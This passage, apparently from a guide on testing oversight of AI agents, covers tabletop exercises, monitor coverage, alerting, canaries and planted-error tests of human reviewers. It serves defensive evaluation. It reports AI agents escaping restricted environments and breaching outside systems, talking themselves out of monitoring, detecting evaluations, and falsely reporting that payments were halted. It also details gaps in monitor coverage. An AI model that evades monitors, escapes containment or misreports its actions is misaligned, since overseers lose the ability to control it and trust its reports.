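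| 1:30 | A supplier complains that the company has marked its invoice as paid, but the money went to an account it doesn't know | Supervisor | Whether the supervisor connects the complaint with the alert |
| 2:30 | The vendor that runs the agents does not answer its emergency number | Supervisor | How long the supervisor keeps trying, and whether anyone acts without the vendor |
| 4:00 | The head of purchasing objects that a stop will delay Monday's deliveries | Supervisor | Whether the supervisor treats the objection as a cost to weigh or as a veto |
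| 8:00 | The agent reports that it has held all payments since 3:00, but the bank's log lists a payment every ten seconds | Supervisor and head of finance | Which account they believe, and who orders a stop |

If someone orders a stop early, the facilitator still delivers the remaining injects to see whether anyone withdraws the order. The objection from purchasing or the agent's false report could persuade a nervous person to withdraw it.

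In this run, the supervisor concludes at 2:00, as planned, that the payments are wrong and still going out. The supervisor calls the head of finance and describes the problem. The head of finance says "Thanks, keep me informed" and hangs up, believing that the supervisor has the authority to stop the agents and is about to use it. The supervisor waits, believing that only the head of finance can authorise a stop. When purchasing objects at 4:00, the supervisor replies that finance is deciding. At 8:00 the head of finance is surprised by the bank's log and calls the supervisor, but the line is busy because the supervisor is trying the vendor again. The two speak at 11:30 and discover the misunderstanding, and the head of finance orders the stop at 12:00.

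The decision took 10 minutes instead of 1. If the other four steps take the planned minute each, the stopping time is 14 minutes and the loss is

14 × 6 × 2,000 = 168,000 euros,

which is 2.8 times the loss limit. The company had already reached the limit at 5:00, while each of the two thought the matter was in the other's hands.

Before any discussion, the observer asks all three players to write down who could have authorised the stop and when they thought it had happened, because memories change quickly once people hear each other's versions. The supervisor and the head of finance had already named each other in the company's questionnaire. The exercise also shows the consequences, and how an ordinary polite phone call can leave both people believing they have dealt with the problem.

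The plan allows one minute for the decision, which leaves hardly any time to reach a superior at night. The simplest remedy is to let the supervisor stop all agents without first getting approval and inform the head of finance afterwards. Purchasing may reasonably object that a supervisor with this authority will sometimes stop the agents unnecessarily.

The company can settle this argument in advance with a rough calculation. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 20,000 euros and it would take another ten minutes to be certain that the payments are wrong. If p is the probability that they are wrong, waiting costs p × 120,000 euros on average, while stopping at once risks (1 − p) × 20,000 euros on an unnecessary stop. Stopping at once is cheaper if

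p × 120,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000,

that is, if p is greater than one in seven. A supervisor with an odd alert and a supplier's complaint would be well past that point. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely at 3 a.m., so the company should turn the result into a plain rule, for example that the supervisor stops the agents whenever an alert and an outside complaint concern the same payments. It then runs the exercise again with a different scenario and, if possible, a different supervisor.

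### Do tabletop exercises improve later performance?

Most of the evidence on tabletop exercises comes from emergency medicine and public health, which have used them for decades. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, found that frequent exercises appear to strengthen preparedness. Their study was observational, so part of the link may exist because well-run organisations both exercise more and perform better. Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* summarises a 2023 review of 29 articles that describes simulation as an excellent tool for disaster planning and response. The review mixes tabletops with full-scale exercises and recommends more rigorous evaluation.

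The usual weakness in studies of tabletop exercises is the outcome they measure. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, ran 31 tabletops with American health departments and evaluated them through participants' self-evaluations, after-action reports and evaluation forms. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* found that nurses scored higher on knowledge after a tabletop programme, but a knowledge test is a limited guide to how they would perform on a ward during an outbreak. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, covers 15 articles, 10 of which describe a single exercise. A single exercise can reveal gaps in a plan, but it can't show that the next response was better.

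Cybersecurity has even less research on tabletop exercises. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* and found relatively few published papers. No study seems to have followed a team that oversees AI agents from an exercise to a real incident.

There is decent evidence that tabletops reveal gaps and teach people the plan, but weak evidence that they make the response to a real incident faster or better. How a company runs them probably matters a good deal. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making*, a review of 95 articles, stresses that people must learn from a training situation, not just be exposed to it. This is a reason for the written follow-up and the repeat exercise, which busy organisations are most tempted to skip. The payment company can check for learning by comparing the minutes from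 assessment to order across exercises, though an improvement would show only that its staff had become better at exercises.

### What the discussion leaves untested

A tabletop exercise tests authority, escalation and communication well because these consist largely of what people believe and tell each other. If two people can't work out who gives the order on a weekday afternoon, when they can phone the right colleagues, they are unlikely to manage it at night. Success is less informative than failure because players talk through what they would do without demonstrating it, as DomPrep, a publication on emergency preparedness, points out. It adds that there is no industry standard for judging whether such exercises are effective.

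In a tabletop exercise, when the supervisor says "I suspend the agents' access", the facilitator has to assume that the login works and that no payments remain queued at the bank. The facilitator also assumes that someone saw the alert within a minute. Testing whether the agents stop requires what Homeland Security Newswire calls a stand-down drill.

The players were also already present, awake and expecting something to happen, and no money was actually leaving the bank. The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* includes lessons from an Irish exercise in which participants struggled to use communication protocols in real time. The exercise's evaluators warned that people easily become confused about roles in the chaos of an incident.

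The company can reduce this problem without touching the live system. The auditor phones the supervisor without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, says that this is an exercise, reads out the alert and the complaint, and times how long it takes for someone to give the order to stop. This would test whether people answer the phone and can think clearly when woken. A good result would raise the company's answer on who can order a stop from "asserted" to "demonstrated without warning". The answer about the emergency account would stay at "documented", because nobody has logged in with it.

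## Testing whether monitoring notices a problem and alerts someone

In the tabletop exercise, the facilitator handed the supervisor an alert. In a real incident, the alert has to come from a monitor, a program (often an AI model) that checks agents' actions and raises alerts. The alert arrives only if the monitor checks the relevant activity, flags the problem and gets a message to someone on duty. An organisation can measure each of these steps separately. The results in the table are invented.

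| Rate | What it measures | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of agents' activity that the monitor checks | Compare the monitor's records with independent logs | 90% |
| Alert rate | How often a problem in checked activity raises an alert | Plant harmless test events | 80% |
| Delivery rate | How often an alert reaches a person on duty in time | Send test alerts at all hours | 70% |

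None of these figures looks alarming by itself, but together they give

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.504,

so only about half of all problems would come to someone's attention in time. Improving the lowest rate helps most. Raising delivery to 90% would bring the total to 65%, while perfect coverage would bring it only to 56%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, meaning that a problem's chance of getting through one step doesn't affect its chance at the next. If they are not independent, but each rate still holds for problems as a whole, the total can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It is 40% if the steps fail on different problems, because the losses of 10%, 20% and 30% then add up to 60%. It is 70% if the failures overlap completely, for example because the payments that the monitor misses all go out on Sunday nights, when nobody would have answered the phone.

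Problems may also cluster in the activity that the monitor doesn't cover. A monitor that covers 90% of activity could therefore check a much smaller share of the problems. If half of all wrong payments came from the unmonitored tenth, perhaps from a new service that nobody had connected to the monitor, the total would fall to 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 28%.

Testers can avoid these assumptions by testing the whole chain at once. They plant an event among the agents' ordinary activity and record whether a person responds in time. This is more disruptive, since it sometimes means waking people. Testers also still need records from each step to find where a failure occurred.

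### Comparing the monitor's records with other logs

To measure coverage, a tester needs a list of the agents' actions that comes from neither the agents nor the monitor. The invented payment company can use its bank's records. At an average of 6 payments a minute, its agents release 8,640 payments in 24 hours. If the monitor has records of 7,776, coverage is 90%. The tester then sorts the 864 missing payments by agent, hour and service. If they all went through one service, an engineer can connect that service to the monitor. If they fall in the busiest hours, the monitor may be dropping records under load.

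Most agents leave records that are less orderly than a bank statement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, collects the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One difficulty is fragmented logging. The parts of a distributed system keep separate records, and delays between them make it hard to establish what every agent was doing at a given moment. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, and a company's own logs may not show that use. The report doesn't estimate how common each difficulty is.

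The most detailed public figures on monitoring coverage are about OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026) say in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to OpenAI's code, documentation and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page internal report, mostly about what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable the monitoring.

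An estimated 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) and CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This estimate covers traffic through one OpenAI interface from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and excludes agents on another internal service whose size METR couldn't determine. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the estimate was 99.2%.

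Bot Mutiny reports that on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic, meaning traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor, probably went unmonitored between May and July. If so, the monitor checked about 89% of all Codex traffic in those months (0.992 × 0.90). OpenAI's staff had found the cause of the gap before the review began and fixed it during the review. The monitor itself seems to have been reliable, with errors on less than 0.2% of requests.

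Bot Mutiny adds that in March, OpenAI had put the share of coding-agent traffic outside its monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%. That figure may have been correct at the time, under the definition OpenAI used. But a company that counts the traffic it has set up for monitoring will get a higher coverage figure than one that counts the traffic its monitor received, and an overseer needs the second figure to know how much is being watched.

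The estimates describe the system up to 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has since told METR that it repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI said in October that it now monitors all internal Codex traffic. It also said it monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These are again OpenAI's statements about its coverage, and comparing them with independent logs would show how much of that activity reaches the monitors.

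The July attack on Hugging Face shows why coverage comes first. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the attack began in internal evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors, so their alert rate made no difference. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports that the METR and Redwood reviewers advised OpenAI to check that monitoring takes place and to reassess the system periodically. The payment company could check that its monitor is running by automatically comparing the monitor's records with the bank's every night.

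Outsiders may eventually get more figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions. Readers could compare companies only if every company counted coverage the same way.

### Planted events and canaries

Testers measure the alert rate by planting events that look like problems but can do no harm. At the payment company, an auditor invents a supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, then submits duplicate invoices and invoices with altered bank details. The auditor keeps a list of the events and tells only one other person, who can call off the test. Afterwards, the auditor checks which events raised an alert.

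The auditor also has to count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every payment would catch every planted event. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 8,640 daily payments, the supervisor would get about 86 false alerts a day, or one every 17 minutes, and would probably soon stop reading them. The company has to decide how unusual a payment must be before the monitor flags it. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops asked for such thresholds but often found it unclear what to monitor in the first place.

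Counting alerts from normal operation can't replace planting problems, because the count doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. The news site AINews reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over about five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many because of OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none raised an alert at the highest level. Serious problems may have been rare, or the monitor may have missed some. Testers who plant problems know how many there are to catch, so they can count the misses.

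METR gave agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one and had another model review their actions for signs of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps its old monitor should therefore test the alert rate again. Specialists can also test a monitor by trying to get past it. METR (2026) did this with part of Anthropic's monitoring, which led to several repairs.

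A canary is a decoy file, record or credential that nobody has a reason to access, so any access is suspicious. The payment company could add a fictitious supplier to its database, or leave a non-working bank login where a straying agent might find it. Canaries are easy to set up and cause few false alarms if someone first exempts programs that read every file, such as backup tools. The tester then accesses the canary on purpose to check that it triggers an alert and to measure how long the alert takes.

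Canaries detect agents that go where they shouldn't, but they would miss an agent that pays a genuine supplier twice, because it uses only the records and accounts it needs for its work. The company needs planted invoices to test whether monitoring catches duplicate payments.

### How many trials are enough

If an auditor plants 20 events and the monitor catches them all, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the monitor's miss rate is below about 14%. A monitor that missed 14% of such events would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

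In general, after n trials without a miss, the highest miss rate p that the result still allows at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A good approximation is p ≈ 3/n. One miss makes the result noticeably weaker.

| Planted events | Misses | Highest miss rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

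A miss rate of 14% would mean one problem in seven raises no alert, and the payment company would learn of it only when a supplier or the bank called. With 12,000 euros at stake each minute, the company should want at least 60 trials. A program can plant harmless invoices over several weeks at little cost. Tests of alert delivery disturb people, so the company will run fewer of them and should be less confident in the results.

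These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the problems the company is worried about. Sixty copies of the same duplicate invoice would mostly test one rule sixty times, and would not test whether the monitor notices altered bank details. The auditor should vary the type of error, the agent and the hour. Repeating a case a few times is also somewhat useful, because a monitor built on an AI model may respond differently to the same event each time.

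### Why planted events may be easier to catch

Testers can plant only problems they have thought of, and the monitor's designers have probably thought of the same ones. Testers also prefer clear-cut errors because these are easy to score, whereas a real fault may start with small deviations that each look normal. A planted event may also be recognizable as a test, for instance because an invented supplier has no payment history. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal use. An alert rate of 80% on planted events is therefore probably higher than the rate for real faults, unless the testers deliberately chose hard cases.

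Replaying real incidents avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents as one way the company evaluates its monitors. When OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from July with its current monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. The Tribune reports that in the real incident, more than 30 hours passed between that first escape and the breach of Hugging Face's systems.

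This is encouraging, but Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of problem would be. A replay also can't show what the security team would have done with the alert.

In September, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. This unplanned test is good evidence that monitoring and alerting can work, since the problem was real. But it is a single case, and OpenAI can't count the events that its monitors missed and nobody has found since.

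Random checks can give an estimate of those misses. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with a quick automated screening, and for some workloads the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this screening to a more thorough AI reviewer. The payment company could have staff check 5% of the payments that raised no alert, or about 430 a day. If they found one wrong payment, they would estimate that the monitor had missed about 20 that day, though an estimate based on a single error is very rough. These checks can find real errors, but only ones that staff can recognise. Rao and colleagues also note that reliable answers to check a live system against are often late, expensive or unavailable.

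### Testing whether the alert reaches a person

To measure the delivery rate, a tester sends alerts through the normal route at random hours and counts how many the person on duty acknowledges within a set time. Nights, holidays and shift changes matter most because alerting tends to depend on one person's phone at those times. The payment company's only delivery test so far was the false alert on a Tuesday afternoon, which covered none of them.

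A test alert sent by hand skips the part of the system that rates a problem's urgency and selects who gets the alert. At OpenAI, only alerts at the highest severity level page the security team immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case in which a monitor kept recording findings but nobody received an alert. At least some delivery tests should therefore start with a planted event and let the monitor raise the alert.

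The alert must also tell its recipient what to do. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. The payment company's alert should name the agent, the payments concerned and the person who can order a stop. The supervisor still has to judge correctly whether the payments are wrong.

When a monitor stops working, it sends no alerts, so staff see the same thing they would see if nothing were wrong. To find out whether anyone would notice, a tester can switch the monitor off and time how long it takes someone to ask about it. At the payment company, a second person should watch the bank's records during the test, because a real fault could occur while the monitor is off. If nobody notices, engineers can make the monitor send a signal every minute and have a separate program raise an alarm when the signal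 doesn't arrive.

Such a signal shows only that the monitor is running, and would continue even if the monitor's alerts were going to an employee who had left. It is better to plant a harmless event every hour and have the separate program check that the resulting alert reaches the on-call phone. The program can then close the alert without waking anyone.

### The detection time at the payment company

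The company's plan allows one minute for detection. The auditor times this step by planting a series of wrong payments on a Saturday night, all to an account the company owns. The alert reaches the supervisor after five minutes.

| What happens | Time taken | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The first wrong payment waits for the monitor's next check | 3 min 30 s | 3:30 |
| The monitor analyses the payments and raises an alert | 30 s | 4:00 |
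| The alert passes through the messaging service to the on-call phone | 20 s | 4:20 |
| The supervisor picks up the phone and acknowledges the alert | 40 s | 5:00 |

The supervisor responded as quickly as on the Tuesday. Most of the delay came from the monitor, which checks payments in batches every four minutes. In a real fault, the company would have reached its loss limit before the supervisor began assessing the problem. If the remaining four steps took one minute each, as planned, the stopping time would be 9 minutes and the loss 108,000 euros. If the decision instead took ten minutes, as it did in the tabletop exercise, the stopping time would be 18 minutes and the loss 216,000 euros.

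When a monitor checks at fixed intervals, the interval has to be based on the loss limit, because a problem can go unnoticed for half an interval on average and a full interval at worst. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI checks Codex traffic at the end of each turn of an agent's work, among other points, and is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes. A 30-minute interval may suit coding work, but at the payment company it could let through 180 payments, worth 360,000 euros in total.

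If the company's monitor ran every 30 seconds, detection would take at most 2 minutes at the speeds measured on Saturday. The whole plan would then need 6 minutes, which is still one too many. The company could make up the difference by slowing the agents to 5 payments a minute, because

6 × 5 × 2,000 = 60,000 euros.

It could also have the monitor check each payment before the harness releases it. AINews reports that OpenAI's long-term plans for its own agents include this kind of blocking. Suppliers would get their money half a minute later, but the wrong payments that the monitor caught would be stopped. With an alert rate of 80%, one wrong payment in five would still go out.

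## Testing whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A reviewer test checks whether a person can tell an agent's sound actions from its faulty ones, and how long that takes. A fast alert achieves nothing if the supervisor reads it and wrongly concludes that all is well, and an approver who agrees to everything adds only delay. Experiments suggest that people often miss errors in work they have looked at, and that they feel confident when they do.

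### An experiment with hidden defects

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming worked with a coding agent. Each participant did six short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. Participants could submit the code only after it passed automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

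The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but still passed the checks. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
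| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the final sort | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that follow each other without a gap | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

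The detection rate varied ninefold between tasks, but participants' confidence hardly changed. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running a test or reopening the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

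Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in 30. They fixed 26 of these 30 defects, and two more by other routes.

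The billing task shows why the choice of check matters. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed despite the defect, while a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. A company that logged only whether its reviewers did some extra checking would have recorded 92% here, although 39% of defects were fixed.

Gaze, heart rate and breathing, recorded by smart glasses and a watch, didn't reliably show when a participant was about to miss a defect either. The time spent on each defect was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the resolved defects, they also spent more of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that slower review catches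 more defects.

Reviewers' knowledge of the work seems to matter more than their knowledge of the tool. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the invented payment company should choose approvers who understand invoices over those who are enthusiastic about agents.

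Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. Participants were also more alert just after a visible failure, when they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that last group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

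The 39% shouldn't be applied to other workplaces. The participants were between 19 and 35, the tasks were short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because little was at stake. People whose jobs depend on the result might do better. But the agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, and reviewers who see an error once a week might do worse because they have less reason to stay alert.

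A company could also borrow designs from other experiments. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies websites with manipulative designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone, as a baseline, and eight while overseeing OpenAI's agent Operator. If people spot a trick when they work alone but miss it when they watch the agent, the problem lies in the overseeing, and more training in the task may not fix it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested permission decisions with 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far. A mixture like this shows how often people refuse necessary actions as well as how often they allow harmful ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) concentrates on locating and defining errors, which is a separate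 skill from sensing that something is wrong. A payment supervisor, for example, needs this skill to identify which invoice has the error.

### How people oversee agents at work

Experiments show what people can do when a researcher asks them to check something. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead describes what people do in their ordinary work, based on interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly. The developers put effort into configuring agents, planning the work with them and reviewing the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

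The developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent a good while working out how to change even a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, developers also felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. They had therefore adopted four shortcuts. For each one, the payment company could plant an error to test whether its own reviewers rely on the same shortcut.

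| Shortcut | Planted error that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The plan names the right supplier, but the payment goes to another |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the work is correct | The invoice passes every automatic check, but nobody ordered the goods |
| Skimming for anything that looks odd | Two digits of a long account number have changed places |
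| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | A foreign invoice applies the wrong tax rule |

One developer used an agent to ship a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, since an approver with ten seconds per payment can't do much more than skim. But a company should know which errors reviewers miss when they take these shortcuts. The interviews can't show this because they record only what developers said about their habits, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and habits may differ elsewhere. At least one developer claimed to read and approve every line in serious projects.

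A careful reviewer who checks only the result can miss an error, because a bad procedure can produce a correct result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team noticed the error only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

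The payment company could have the same problem. An agent that copies the amount from the purchase order without reading the invoice is right whenever the two agree. A reviewer who compares amounts will approve its work until an invoice differs from its purchase order.

Checking the procedure takes a long time, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. A company can't check every payment this way, but it can check a small random sample and every payment of a type that reviewers judged badly in a planted-error test.

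### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement, and people find it hard to switch to slow analysis halfway through. Overseers also lose practice at the work they have handed over, an irony Bainbridge described. Developers may then use the approvals as feedback to train or evaluate the agent. The agent could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken review further.

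For decades, researchers have documented complacency and loss of skill among people who use automation, and early studies of AI users point in the same direction. The evidence for the training loop is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues infer it from how developers use feedback, and they call it a potential loop.

The paper also answers three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that explanations take attention to read, can be wrong, and can persuade people to trust an agent too much. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply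 that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway.

*Looks Fine to Me* bears on the first objection. Experience with agents did not make people better at finding defects, which counts against the idea that they adapt simply through use. But they improved noticeably after seeing which errors they had missed. People may well adapt if someone tells them about their mistakes, but in ordinary work an approver often never hears about an error that got through.

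The interview study, the primer and the position paper share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups. None of these papers follows the same reviewers over months, which would be needed to show a decline. An organisation that regularly plants errors would have this evidence about its own staff.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airport security offers a precedent called threat image projection, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. After a screener flags or misses one of these images, the machine displays a message identifying it as a test. The airport also gets a record of how many test images its staff catch.

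The method also addresses people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study in Nature, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Test images make weapons appear more often on the screen, which may help to keep screeners looking.

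If a company plants errors for only one month a year, its reviewers will therefore probably catch more in that month than in the other eleven. A low, steady rate of planted errors gives a more accurate figure and may keep performance up. The comparison with airports is limited because judging an invoice takes longer than spotting a shape in an image and requires different knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output for the same purpose. At the payment company, an auditor would prepare the errors, ideally from the company's own past mistakes with names and amounts changed. The auditor should include both easy and hard errors and give all reviewers a comparable mixture. In *Looks Fine to Me*, someone given the billing task would have looked far more competent than someone given the timetable task.

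The errors then enter the normal queue at the normal pace. If the auditor reduces the workload so that reviewers have time for the test, the result won't show how well they catch errors under their usual workload. The sample should include the end of a night shift. A company that rotates its reviewers every two hours can compare how many of the errors they catch in the first and last half-hours to see whether two hours is too long.

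Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. The improvement in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests how much suspicion alone can change performance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* kept its participants unaware of the study's purpose for the same reason.

No planted error may take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. The company can give the harness a hidden list of the planted payments so that it discards them after the reviewer's decision. As a second safeguard, the payments are addressed to an account that the company owns, as in the monitoring test. The auditor tries both safeguards in a test account before starting. A second person can again call off the test.

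After the decision, the reviewer should quickly learn the result and what would have revealed the error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, because managers can reuse the data to judge performance. The company should decide beforehand who sees individual results and rule out using them for pay or dismissal. This helps keep the test accurate as well as fair, because reviewers who fear punishment have a reason to reject anything doubtful or to warn each other about the test. If most reviewers miss the same error, the company should first check whether the screen they work with is contributing to the problem.

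Between tests, ordinary logs can give early warnings. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The approval rate alone means little, because a reviewer who approves 99% of payments may be careless, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. Reviewers who know the company times them can also leave a window open while they do something else, so these measures can't replace planted errors.

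### Why the share of errors caught is not enough

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the tester needs to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions the reviewer rejects. To measure the false-alarm rate, someone has to check a sample of rejected actions to see which were sound.

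Suppose the company tests two reviewers. Reviewer A catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of sound payments, while Reviewer B catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of sound payments. If the company looked only at the share of errors each reviewer caught, it would prefer A.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which describes how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart:

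d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The formula assumes that every payment looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Sound payments form one bell curve, and faulty ones form another centred on a higher level of suspicion. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and it is zero when the reviewer is guessing.

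- Reviewer A: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5
- Reviewer B: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9

B is the better judge but is slow to object, while A objects readily. A reviewer's threshold for rejecting a payment is separate from their ability to judge it, and is easier to change. The model predicts that B would catch about 95% of errors if B became as quick to reject as A, with a 40% false-alarm rate, and that A would catch only about 46% if A became as slow to reject as B. These predictions assume that both bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of a real reviewer. The rates themselves are also uncertain unless the auditor plants many errors, for the same reason as in a test of a monitor.

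The choice between two reviewers depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as long as neither reviewer changes their habits. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that go out | 10 | 40 |
| Loss at 2,000 euros each | 20,000 euros | 80,000 euros |
| Sound payments held up | 3,960 | 495 |
| Share of rejected payments that are wrong | 2% | 11% |

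Compared with B, A saves 60,000 euros but holds up 3,465 more sound payments. A is the better choice only if holding up a sound payment costs less than about 17 euros. When only one payment in a thousand is wrong, this threshold falls to about 1.70 euros, so B will usually be better.

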